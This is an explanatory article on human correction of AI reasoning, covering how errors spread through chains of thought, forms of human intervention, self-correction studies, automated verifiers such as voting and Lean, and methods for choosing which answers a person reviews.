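# Human correction of AI reasoning: how it works and when it helps

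## What it means to correct an AI's reasoning

Human correction of AI reasoning means having a person check, correct or redirect an AI system's work before the result is final. Engineers call this having a human in the loop. The person may spot a wrong multiplication, supply a fact the system lacked, or point out that the system is solving the wrong problem. This is possible because many current systems do much of their work in written steps, which a person can at least in principle read. Whether correction improves the results depends on how often the system is wrong by itself, whether anybody notices, and what the system then does with the correction.

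### Models, chains of thought and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a given text, one small piece at a time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in its neural network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers set the weights by pre-training the model on billions or trillions of examples, then post-training it, which means refining it with selected examples or rewarding it for good outputs. The weights ordinarily don't change when someone later asks the finished model a question.

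A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a long chain of thought first. The Safety Report compares the two kinds of model on a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately gave "sugar cube" and then defended that answer line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rejected the pencil and the candle because height has little to do with how people make or use them, and answered coffee.

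The word "reasoning" is contested when applied to AI. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out that the researchers who popularised the chain of thought left open whether the model is actually reasoning, but omitted that caveat from their paper's title. Human correction can work whether or not the model is actually reasoning, because it needs only steps that a person can read and a model whose later output depends on those steps.

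An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code, over many steps. This is close to the working definition in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that an agent works "with little to no human oversight", which fits poorly here because people do interrupt agents and agents do stop to ask them questions. Correcting an agent late is also riskier than correcting text late, because some of its actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone.

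### How one wrong line spreads

Take a small problem, invented for the purpose. A school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils, gives 28 pencils away and divides the rest equally among 4 classes. How many does each class get? Suppose a model writes:

1. 14 × 12 = 148
2. 148 − 28 = 120
3. 120 ÷ 4 = 30

The first line is wrong: 14 × 12 is 168, and each class should get 35. Lines 2 and 3 add no new mistakes, but their results are wrong because they rely on line 1. Anyone who grades chains step by step has to decide how to grade such lines. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoided the ambiguity by cutting off every chain after its first incorrect step. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the usual flawed chain as having a sound opening, a faulty middle, and a later stretch whose strategy may be fine but which carries the earlier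 error along.

This means that the person checking sees the error in a different place from where it began. That hardly matters in a three-line sum, but one case in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) involved 97 steps of reasoning. A participant traced the error from the final answer back to its origin using a diagram of which steps depended on which.

The error spreads because a language model computes each new piece of text from all the text before it, including its own earlier lines. The model therefore takes the 148 as given when it writes line 2. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the arithmetic for long tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and no error is ever repaired, the probability that all t steps succeed is p^t. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time, and the chance of having made no errors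 falls below 50% at the 69th step. At 99.9% per step, that chance stays above 50% for nearly 700 steps.

Errors in an AI's reasoning tend to come in runs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. That difference could arise simply because hard steps are often close together. Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors cause more errors by having models keep a running sum and planting wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse models without a thinking mode did at turn 100, and using larger models did not fix the problem.

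Models can also repair errors. In the same experiment, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct chains of thought from nine reasoning models, inserted a wrong step, a false fact or irrelevant text, and let each model continue from there. The models mostly recovered, often after writing "Wait", but their chains grew longer. The experiment used only problems that all the models had already solved, so it doesn't show how well they recover on problems at the edge of their ability. A wrong step therefore spoils what follows by default in an ordinary language model, while in a reasoning model it only might, and the risk is smaller in larger models.

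The effect of an error also depends on where it occurs. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) planted single numerical errors in grade-school math solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Accuracy dropped by 14.64% for an error at the second step and by 51.69% for one at the fourth and last. By contrast, Von Recum and colleagues found early disturbances more harmful, and *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found reasoning models especially vulnerable at their first step. These results are probably compatible, because the last line of a four-line solution is nearly the answer itself, whereas a long chain may well have reached its answer some time before it ends.

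A model can also reach the right answer through an invalid chain. If the model had slipped again in line 2 and written 148 − 8 = 140, it would have arrived at 35. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often this happens, using artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid chain. More than half of those chains passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because some step used the wrong quantities. The models were tiny and the problems were longer than any they had trained on, so the rate can't be assumed to hold for current commercial systems. But for those systems too, checking an answer is a separate task from checking its steps.

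Puduppully and colleagues add that a network may have done sound computation internally even when its chain of thought is invalid. Correcting a chain of thought changes the text the model continues from, but may not change whatever produced the error.

### The forms correction takes

The easiest form of correction for the person is answering a question. The system stops and sends one, such as whether the 28 pencils are taken out before or after the classes get their share. Passing a case or a question to a person in this way is called escalation. The person does not have to spot errors, but can help only where the system escalates, and a model that has written 148 without any sign of doubt will not escalate line 1.

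A person can choose to interrupt an AI system while it is still working. The number of interruptions is a poor measure of the system's errors because people also interrupt for other reasons. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) sorts interruptions of web-browsing agents into additions, revisions and retractions, all of which can happen without a mistake by the agent, such as when the user's circumstances change. In Anthropic's sample from its coding agent Claude Code, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. Other interruptions came from people who found the agent slow or already had what they needed.

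A person can also edit the step itself, changing 148 to 168 and letting the model continue from the corrected line. An early version of this, the Manual Correction System in *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought* (Cai, Chang and Han, 2023), let people modify, add or delete single lines. The more familiar alternative is to tell the model in the chat that line 1 is wrong, but Zhou and colleagues describe how the model can admit the mistake and then repeat it. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) notes that editing requires access to the intermediate reasoning and a way to intervene during generation, and many proprietary interfaces offer neither.

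Reviewing a finished answer is the easiest form of correction to organise. The reviewer sees an answer such as "30 pencils each" and accepts it, replaces it or sends it back. But a reviewer who sees only the answer will pass reasoning that contains two errors that cancel out.

The last form of correction is labelling steps for later training. The person marks line 1 as wrong, and the mark goes into a dataset. Training on judgments of individual steps is called process supervision. The common alternative is to reward results. According to Puduppully and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero earned rewards for the correctness and format of its answers, whatever its reasoning chain contained. Under that scheme, the pencil solution gets full marks because its two slips cancel out.

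Labelling differs from the other forms of correction because it can change the model itself. An answer to a question, an interruption, an edit or a review changes only the text of one piece of work. It helps this school with these pencils, but the model is just as likely to get 14 × 12 wrong in a new conversation. Labels change the model's weights once developers train on them, so they may help with every later problem, but they don't fix the answer that the person labelled. The survey by Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, lists this lack of effect on completed work among the drawbacks of feedback given after a task. Some systems can also improve later answers without changing the weights, by storing a successful plan and reusing it. Evidence that edits fix individual answers therefore doesn't show that the model has learned anything,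 nor does an improvement from training show that edits would help with a current task.

### Better than what?

A claim that human correction helps is always a claim against some alternative, and there are four that matter.

The usual baseline for judging human correction is the same model working alone. It isolates what the person adds, but it is also the easiest baseline to beat when the model is weak. The second baseline is the person working alone. A team that does better than its human member shows augmentation, whether or not it beats the AI. The third, stricter baseline is whichever of the two does better alone. Suppose a model scores 80%, an expert 90% and the pair together 86%. The pair has improved on the model, but the user would have done better to give the expert the whole job. In controlled comparisons, only a team that beats both of its members shows synergy. Zou and colleagues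 use the word more loosely to mean combining human and machine strengths, which they call the core idea of human-agent systems. Synergy in this sense is a design aim, and it could be present even in a team that performs worse than its AI alone.

The fourth comparison, which is easy to leave out, is with an automated corrector on the same budget. Software can now do much of what a human corrector does. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a program that picks out mathematical claims while a model is still writing and checks each one. When a check fails, the program halts the model, discards everything after the faulty step and appends a phrase such as "Let me redo that step." On the pencil problem, this would have the same effect as a person pointing at line 1. Even cruder methods can match human correction. In Cai and colleagues' tests with GPT-3 on SVAMP, a set of word problems,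 manual correction raised accuracy from 68.0% to 74.6%, while a majority vote over five sampled answers reached 75.7% with no person involved. If the money for an hour of an expert's attention would buy a great many extra samples or checks, the expert has to improve accuracy more than they would.

### A formula for the trade

A simple piece of bookkeeping shows how the parts fit together. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are made up.

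team accuracy = a + (1 − a)·s·f·u − a·r·h

Here a is the model's accuracy without human correction, and s is the share of its wrong answers that reach a person. For those answers, f is the chance that the person finds the fault and supplies a right fix, and u is the chance that the model then acts on the correction (uptake). The share of the model's right answers that reach the person is r, and h is the chance that the person makes such an answer wrong. The middle term is the accuracy gained from correction, and the last term is the accuracy lost.

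Suppose there are 1,000 answers, with s = 0.7, f = 0.6, u = 0.8, r = 0.2 and h = 0.05, and counts are rounded to whole numbers.

| | Model at 80% | Model at 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers at the start | 200 | 30 |
| Wrong answers that reach the person | 140 | 21 |
| Wrong answers put right | 67 | 10 |
| Right answers that reach the person | 160 | 194 |
| Right answers spoiled | 8 | 10 |
| Team accuracy | about 86% | about 97% |

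The same person adds six points to the weaker model's accuracy and nothing to the stronger model's, despite looking at 215 answers in the second case. At these rates, the person breaks even when the model's accuracy is just above 97% and does net harm when it is higher. If h were 10% instead of 5%, the person would lower the stronger model's accuracy to about 96%.

The gain is also a product of three probabilities, so it can be small even when each of them is fairly high. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, only about a third of the errors are repaired. The factor f also combines several steps. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which is about models revising their own work, separates detecting that something is wrong, locating it and correcting it. A person correcting a model has to do all three.

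The formula treats the rates as fixed, but they surely vary. A stronger model's remaining mistakes may be subtler, so f would fall as a rises, and the case for human correction would weaken faster than the table shows. Better selection strengthens that case by raising s and lowering r. The formula also counts all errors equally and leaves out the person's time. An automated corrector has its own values for the same five rates, so the same formula can be used to compare it with a person.

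Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the same structure in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, a study of models that revise their own answers. They write accuracy after revision as the share of right answers kept plus the share of wrong answers fixed, each weighted by how common such answers were at the start. In the notation above, the model keeps 1 − r·h of its right answers and fixes s·f·u of its wrong ones. On grade-school mathematics, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) kept 96.8% of its right answers and fixed 23.9% of its wrong ones, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. It lost more right answers than it fixed wrong ones because it started with almost fifteen right answers for every wrong one. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science test, self-revision by five models without a thinking mode similarly lowered accuracy by 2.6% on easy questions, where most first answers were already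 right, and by 1.1% on hard ones.

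## What models can correct without a person

Those losses come from self-correction, in which a model revises its own reasoning without outside information about whether it is right. This is the easiest alternative to human correction, since it takes only another pass by the same model. Two papers from 2023 showed that it was unreliable at the time, and together they gave good reason to use human help.

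### Self-correction in 2023

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked a model a question, asked it to review its answer for problems, and then asked the question again with the review attached. They ran up to two rounds of this. They also repeated a design from earlier papers that was more favorable to the model, in which the experimenters checked each answer against the answer key and stopped as soon as the model was right.

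| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school math | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, grade-school math | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without the answer key, every model tested ended below its first score. GPT-3.5's score collapsed on the common-sense questions because they were multiple-choice, the wrong options often looked relevant, and a request to review the answer pushed the model towards one of them. The key helped mainly by keeping models from changing right answers. In a multiple-choice test, learning that the current option was wrong was also a large hint.

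Some earlier gains from self-correction came from feedback prompts that spelled out requirements the first prompt had left vague, as in a previous study's test of writing under constraints. When Huang and colleagues moved those requirements into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) studied finding a mistake separately from fixing it. They collected 2,186 chains of thought from Google's PaLM 2 on five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first wrong step, if any, in each. On four of the tasks, at least three people without special expertise judged every chain, and their judgments agreed almost perfectly. The best model, GPT-4, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none only 52.87% of the time.

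The researchers then told PaLM 2 which step contained its first mistake. Their program kept everything before that step, regenerated the step until it differed from the original, and let the model continue from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. When the researchers pointed to a random step instead, only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers were corrected.

This was a real argument for human help, because people could easily do the part that models did badly. They only had to give the number of the wrong step, without knowing the right answer or even how to correct the step.

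However, the researchers had picked tasks on which mistakes would be obvious to anyone, so the near-perfect agreement is weak evidence of whether people can find errors in, say, a long proof. More than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the mistake's location was given correctly, and some right answers that contained a flawed step became wrong. On the task of tracking shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues calculated that their method would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower a stronger model's from 99% to 92.8%.

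The argument also depended on models staying bad at finding errors. In simulations, an error-finder that was right 60% to 70% of the time was accurate enough for corrections to do more good than harm on most of the tasks. The small classifier that the researchers trained to find errors reached at most 38%. Two years later, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still struggled to find the first error in a student's solution, even when given the reference solution.

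### Recovery in mid-solution

By 2025, some models were catching errors without being asked to review their work. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had each of seven models write the opening of a solution. Another model planted an error in it, for example by moving a decimal point or changing a multiplication to a division. The first model then continued the solution from the altered text as if it had written that text itself.

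On grade-school math, the planted error lowered the score of Cohere's small Command R7B from 88.0% to 10.8% and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from 96.4% to 43.1%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%. In one problem, overtime paid 1.2 times the normal rate, but the altered text in Llama's solution used 1.5. Llama first calculated $15 an hour, then went back to the problem's rate and changed the figure to $12.

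The habit of self-checking could be fragile. QwQ 32B Preview, another reasoning model, scored 66.4% when the corrupted opening was its own but 24.0% when a different model had written it. Silver and colleagues suspect that QwQ's training had tied self-checking to its own style of writing.

Planted errors are also probably easier to fix than natural ones. A model that would normally have written 1.2 can notice that 1.5 is wrong, while a mistake of its own may come from a misunderstanding that it still has when it checks again. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), 2026 work by Li found that weaker models fix their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose remaining errors are deeper.

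That pattern isn't universal. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The paper's counts imply that the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, fixed about 9% of its wrong answers on questions without answer options, a smaller share than any other model. On multiple-choice questions it fixed 25%, a larger share than three of the other four.

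### Training a model to correct itself

Models can learn some self-checking from training that doesn't target it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to re-examine its work as it went, even though its rewards didn't depend on the content of its reasoning. Other researchers train the skill directly. Training a model to imitate written corrections works poorly, partly because the mistakes in the examples differ from the model's own.

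*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a two-stage training method. In the first stage, the model sees the correct start of a solution with two possible next steps, and training makes the right step more likely and the wrong one less likely. In the second stage, the wrong step stays in the text, and training favours continuations that flag and replace it over continuations that build on it. With "14 × 12 = 148" already written, the pencil-counting model would learn to prefer "That is wrong: 14 × 12 = 168" to "148 − 28 = 120". The paper calls this reinforcement learning, although the model learns from a fixed set of comparisons (8,416 in the second stage) rather than from its own new attempts.

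The version that added explanations of each mistake, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, raised average accuracy over four tests by 1.0 to 5.4 points on seven base models. Little of the largest gain came from self-correction. The earlier method that the first stage builds on alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct from 65.0% to 69.8%, and the full training raised it to 70.4%. Gains were smaller on newer models, probably because they already corrected themselves more often.

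### How well a second pass works now

The 2023 verdict no longer holds as a general rule. In tests by Stav and colleagues, a second pass improved the pooled results on every benchmark. It helped most on satisfiability problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking them only takes substitution. On average, revision removed 66% of the errors on these problems, and it raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, however, the same model's accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%, because it changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

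Stav and colleagues had picked tasks on which they expected revision to help. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a broader test of 29 models whose weights anyone can download. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of 28 on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. More forceful instructions to switch answers did more harm than good.

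Even at the best rates in that study, strong models would gain little from revising their answers. On grade-school math, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers and changed only 4.2% of its right ones to wrong. At those rates, revision helps only if a model's initial accuracy is below about 92% (48.1 divided by the sum of the two rates). GPT-4 already scored above that on these problems in 2023.

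### Checks from outside

The alternative is an automated verifier, a program or model that checks an answer or a step without a person. Four kinds are common, and they miss different kinds of errors.

The simplest method is majority voting, also known as self-consistency. The system puts the same question to a model several times, with some randomness in the output, and returns the most common final answer. If five attempts at the pencil problem end in 35, 30, 35, 37 and 35, the system returns 35. This works because correct solutions reach the same number, while mistakes tend to produce different ones. In a test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% on grade-school math with one sample, 82.5% with three and 88.2% with nine. A debate in which copies of the model criticised one another scored 83.0%, also using nine responses.

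Voting misses any error that the model makes consistently. If every sample had an independent 76.7% chance of being right on every question, a majority of nine would be right about 96% of the time. The measured 88.2% is lower because the model repeatedly gets some questions wrong, for instance by misreading them the same way each time. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, so it works for numbers but not for essays. And it doesn't show which step went wrong.

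A model critic is a language model that reads a piece of work and lists its faults for another model or a human reviewer. It can find problems that no vote would reveal, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence. But its objections are model output too, so it can miss the same errors as the model it is checking, invent faults or be too lenient. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concluded that one AI reviewer of research papers "cannot be trusted in isolation". Reviewers with access to the materials behind each paper found three kinds of failure.

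AI critics seem to do better when they can run code. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. Maier judges that the agents checked work reliably when they ran the code. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours.

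With a test suite, a model can check code just by running it. The suite calls the program with chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected results. For a function that divides pencils equally among classes, one test might use 14 boxes of 12 pencils, 28 pencils given away and 4 classes, with an expected result of 35 per class. If the function returns 30, the suite reports the failing input and both numbers. This gives a coding agent outside information that self-correction lacks, and the agent can then edit the function and run the suite again.

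Code can pass its tests and still be wrong. A function that always returned 35 would pass the test above. If the person who wrote the test misunderstood when the 28 pencils leave the pile, the agent will make the code match that mistake.

Lean, a programming language and proof checker, solves the first of these problems for mathematics. People or models write a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. When a step fails, Lean marks it and shows what remains unproved, so a model can try again. A finished proof covers every case in the statement, which is why researchers use Lean to check AI-written proofs of open problems.

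Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For instance, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 and 7 ÷ 2 as 3 when working with whole numbers from zero upwards. A careless formal version of a problem about debts or equal shares can therefore be provable even though the intended claim is false.

### Why a mechanical check is worth so much

Like the answer key in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, a mechanical check passes right answers, so they stay unchanged. In the bookkeeping formula, r falls to almost zero, and so does the loss term, so correction still helps even when the model is right 99% of the time. Self-correction doesn't protect right answers in this way, and neither does correction by a person who sometimes "fixes" them.

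A checker also makes repeated guessing worthwhile. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, 20 tries give it an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, and the checker can identify the correct answer. If the answer were chosen by vote instead, the right one would appear only about twice in the 20 tries, and any wrong answer that appeared three times would beat it.

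Developers can also use the same check to reward a model during training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check solutions. The method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to show, as in choosing a new direction for research. Models therefore tend to need checkers least in the fields that have the best ones. A person who wants to help in those fields should probably review the expected values in the tests and the wording of the theorem, which the checkers assume are correct.

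### Work that no program can score

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is an experiment from a paper all three co-authored, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

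The agents handled nearly all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small experiments, and finished with more than half of their budget unused. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

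Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got a similar result when it asked models to design new evaluations. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This is decent evidence for a gap in 2026, but much weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Showing growth would require the same open-ended test at two dates. That comparison may not get easier, because the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the METR report behind that news story.

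There is also evidence that whether a task's results can be checked is a poor guide to whether models can correct their own work. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The agents could measure their success by running experiments and comparing scores, but their best efforts reached only 15% of the human method's gain, because experiments can rule out bad ideas without supplying a good one. Conversely, in Codenames, a word game with no single right clue, four of the five models that Stav and colleagues tested improved when they reconsidered their clues, though only two of the gains were statistically significant. The fifth, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and got worse.

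In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that human experts raised later. One expert complained that the traits under study looked hand-picked, and the agent's own final review used the same word. That internal reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but since both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether it would accept a good one.

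The agents made poor use of the reviews. They responded to fundamental objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer. The AI reviews also identified the faults that the experts considered most damning, but listed them among so many minor complaints that the agents treated them all as roughly equal. The agents had no one to tell them which objection was a reason to start again.

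## Choosing which answers a person should check

A person could have told those agents which objection mattered most, but nobody has time to read everything that AI systems produce, so someone has to choose what to check. In the bookkeeping formula, that choice determines s, the share of wrong answers that reach a person, and r, the share of right answers that do. A reviewer who checks a random fifth of the answers will see about a fifth of the errors, so s and r are both about 0.2. A method of choosing is useful only if it raises s above r, which requires some sign of which answers are likely to be wrong.

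### The Manual Correction System

The Manual Correction System, which Cai and colleagues published in 2023, uses disagreement as the sign. It works in four stages:

1. The model answers the question five times, with some randomness, and writes a chain of thought each time.
2. A program scores how much the five final answers disagree and picks out the questions with the highest scores.
3. For each of those questions, a person reads the most probable chain of thought and modifies, adds or deletes a step.
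4. The model receives the corrected steps and answers again.

The edits are small. In one example, the person corrects the result of 3 × 100 + 8 × 10 + 3 × 1 from 303 to 383. In another, the person deletes a step that subtracts nine Skittles from eight oranges. In a third, the model was asked how many more oaks than willows are in a park but only counted the oaks, so the person adds the missing subtraction.

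The disagreement score is the entropy of the answers:

DE = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the distinct answers, and p is the share of samples that gave each one. With natural logarithms, five different answers score 1.61, and a 3–2 split scores −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4), or 0.67. The five pencil answers 35, 30, 35, 37 and 35 score 0.95. Five identical answers score 0 whether they are right or wrong, so the score never flags a consistent error, such as answering "30 pencils each" all five times.

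Cai and colleagues tested the system on GPT-3, with people correcting the 40% of cases that scored highest. The table shows accuracy on seven of their twelve tests.

| Test | Plain chain of thought | Majority vote | Human correction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 56.5% | 58.9% | 61.6% | 62.9% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 49.2% | 54.4% | 75.4% | 78.4% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 68.0% | 75.7% | 74.6% | 80.1% |
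| ASDiv (word problems) | 73.2% | 77.7% | 75.5% | 79.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.3% | 76.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 60.1% | 61.4% | 60.9% | 62.2% |
| Coinflip (tracking a coin) | 81.4% | 93.2% | 81.4% | 93.2% |

The accuracies are outdated, since GPT-4 was already scoring above 90% on grade-school math in the same year, but the columns are still worth comparing. Majority voting alone beat human correction alone on the last five tests, and human correction did not improve accuracy on Coinflip.

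This is mostly because editing a step can fix an arithmetic slip or a missing unit conversion, but not a misread question or a wrong choice of formula. The paper says that such edits fix most faulty chains, but by its own counts this is true on only three of the twelve tests. On GSM8K, edits could fix about 16% of the faulty chains, and on Coinflip none. Voting helps with misreadings, because a model that misreads a question once may read it correctly in the other samples, but voting does little for calculation errors. Combining the two methods did best because they fix different errors.

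The selection worked fairly well. When people checked every GSM8K chain instead of the top 40%, accuracy rose only to 63.8%. Checking the top 40% had already produced about 70% of the gain from checking them all, whereas checking a random 40% would have produced about 40%.

### What a check costs and what it is worth

Cai and colleagues also proposed a cost-utility model, borrowed from consumer economics, for deciding how much human labour to buy. It treats human labour and AI model use as two goods that a company buys on a fixed budget. The company picks the mix with the highest utility, which the researchers estimated from five users' satisfaction ratings.

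The utility function raises the amount of human labour and the amount of model use each to a fixed power, then multiplies the results. Under any function of this form, the best plan spends a fixed share of the budget on each. With the paper's exponents (1.94 for people and 2.05 for the model), the shares are 49% for people and 51% for the model, however cheap or accurate either becomes. The function also gives zero utility to using only people or only the model, although the same users were fairly satisfied with each option.

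The worked example gives another reason for doubt. On a set of simple equation problems, a person working alone at about the US minimum wage scored 93.2% for 12.5 cents a problem. The full system with voting scored 94.1% for 50.5 cents a problem, of which 48 cents paid for six calls to GPT-3. The system was faster, at 17 seconds a problem against 60, but it would have been cheaper for the company to give the person the whole job. The calculation also leaves out management costs and the effects of delay on customers, though the paper describes both as real costs. It doesn't consider how much harm a particular wrong answer would do, either.

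*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, includes that harm in the decision. Its system estimates the probability p that the model's answer is right and compares the cost of a review with the cost of an undetected error. By that comparison, a review is worthwhile when (1 − p) × (cost of an error) exceeds the cost of the review. If a review costs $2 and an error costs $50, the system should escalate every answer with p below 96%, assuming the reviewer always catches the error. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, the threshold falls to about 93%, because reviews prevent fewer errors.

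A rule like this depends on calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system assigns 96% confidence to answers, about 96% of them are right.

Often the number of reviews is fixed in advance, and the task is to rank the answers. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that a reviewer may be unable to repair the answer most likely to be wrong. They rank answers by multiplying the chance of error by how easily a reviewer could repair it and how serious it is, then dividing by the resources the review takes. A wrong number that the reviewer can correct from a table may then come before a vaguer claim that is more likely to be wrong.

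The researchers compared ranking answers by risk alone with ranking them by review value, which also accounts for how repairable an error is. They used 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Nearly every answer selected by either method was wrong, but ranking by risk selected about 43 errors that could be repaired from the available evidence, while ranking by review value selected about 102. Ranking by review value also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because these were often hard to repair. In one run, it selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of their evidence. No human reviewers took part, and the researchers planted the errors and set the repairability weights themselves, so the size of the gain is specific to this test. The principle seems sound enough to test with real reviewers,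 who differ in what they can fix.

### Errors that every sample repeats

All these rankings need an estimate of the chance of error, and estimates based on disagreement between samples miss errors that every sample repeats. The frequency of such errors depends on the task. On GSM8K, all five samples gave the same answer in only about 3% of GPT-3's errors. On StrategyQA, the five samples agreed on 66% of the questions, and only 66% of those unanimous answers were right. More than half of all the errors on StrategyQA were unanimous. This is likely with yes-or-no questions like StrategyQA's, because each has only one possible wrong answer.

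In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra samples per question from models of up to 72 billion parameters and counted the errors that every sample repeated. As the models grew, these errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, even though errors that varied between samples became much rarer.

Researchers measured how often a detector rated a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where guessing would score 50%. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a detector based on disagreement in meaning between the model's answers to the same question scored 88% on errors that varied and 46% on errors the model repeated. A second model can help detect repeated errors, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B consistently made an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the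 same one only 9.6% of the time. Adding evidence from a second model's internal states improved detection of repeated errors for all four models tested.

Reasoning models make fewer errors, but their errors are more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so the weights were identical. On 500 competition math problems, when the 32-billion-parameter model gave two wrong answers to the same problem, they matched 49% of the time with reasoning on and 30% with it off. The same pattern appeared in all ten comparisons, across five tests and two model sizes.

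Agreement is still a useful signal. On the same math problems, it ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one about 94% of the time with reasoning on, compared with 96% with it off. Across all the tests, turning reasoning on reduced the share of problems on which the models got fewer than half of their samples right from 37% to 14%. A reviewer of a reasoning model should expect fewer errors overall, but more of them in unanimous answers.

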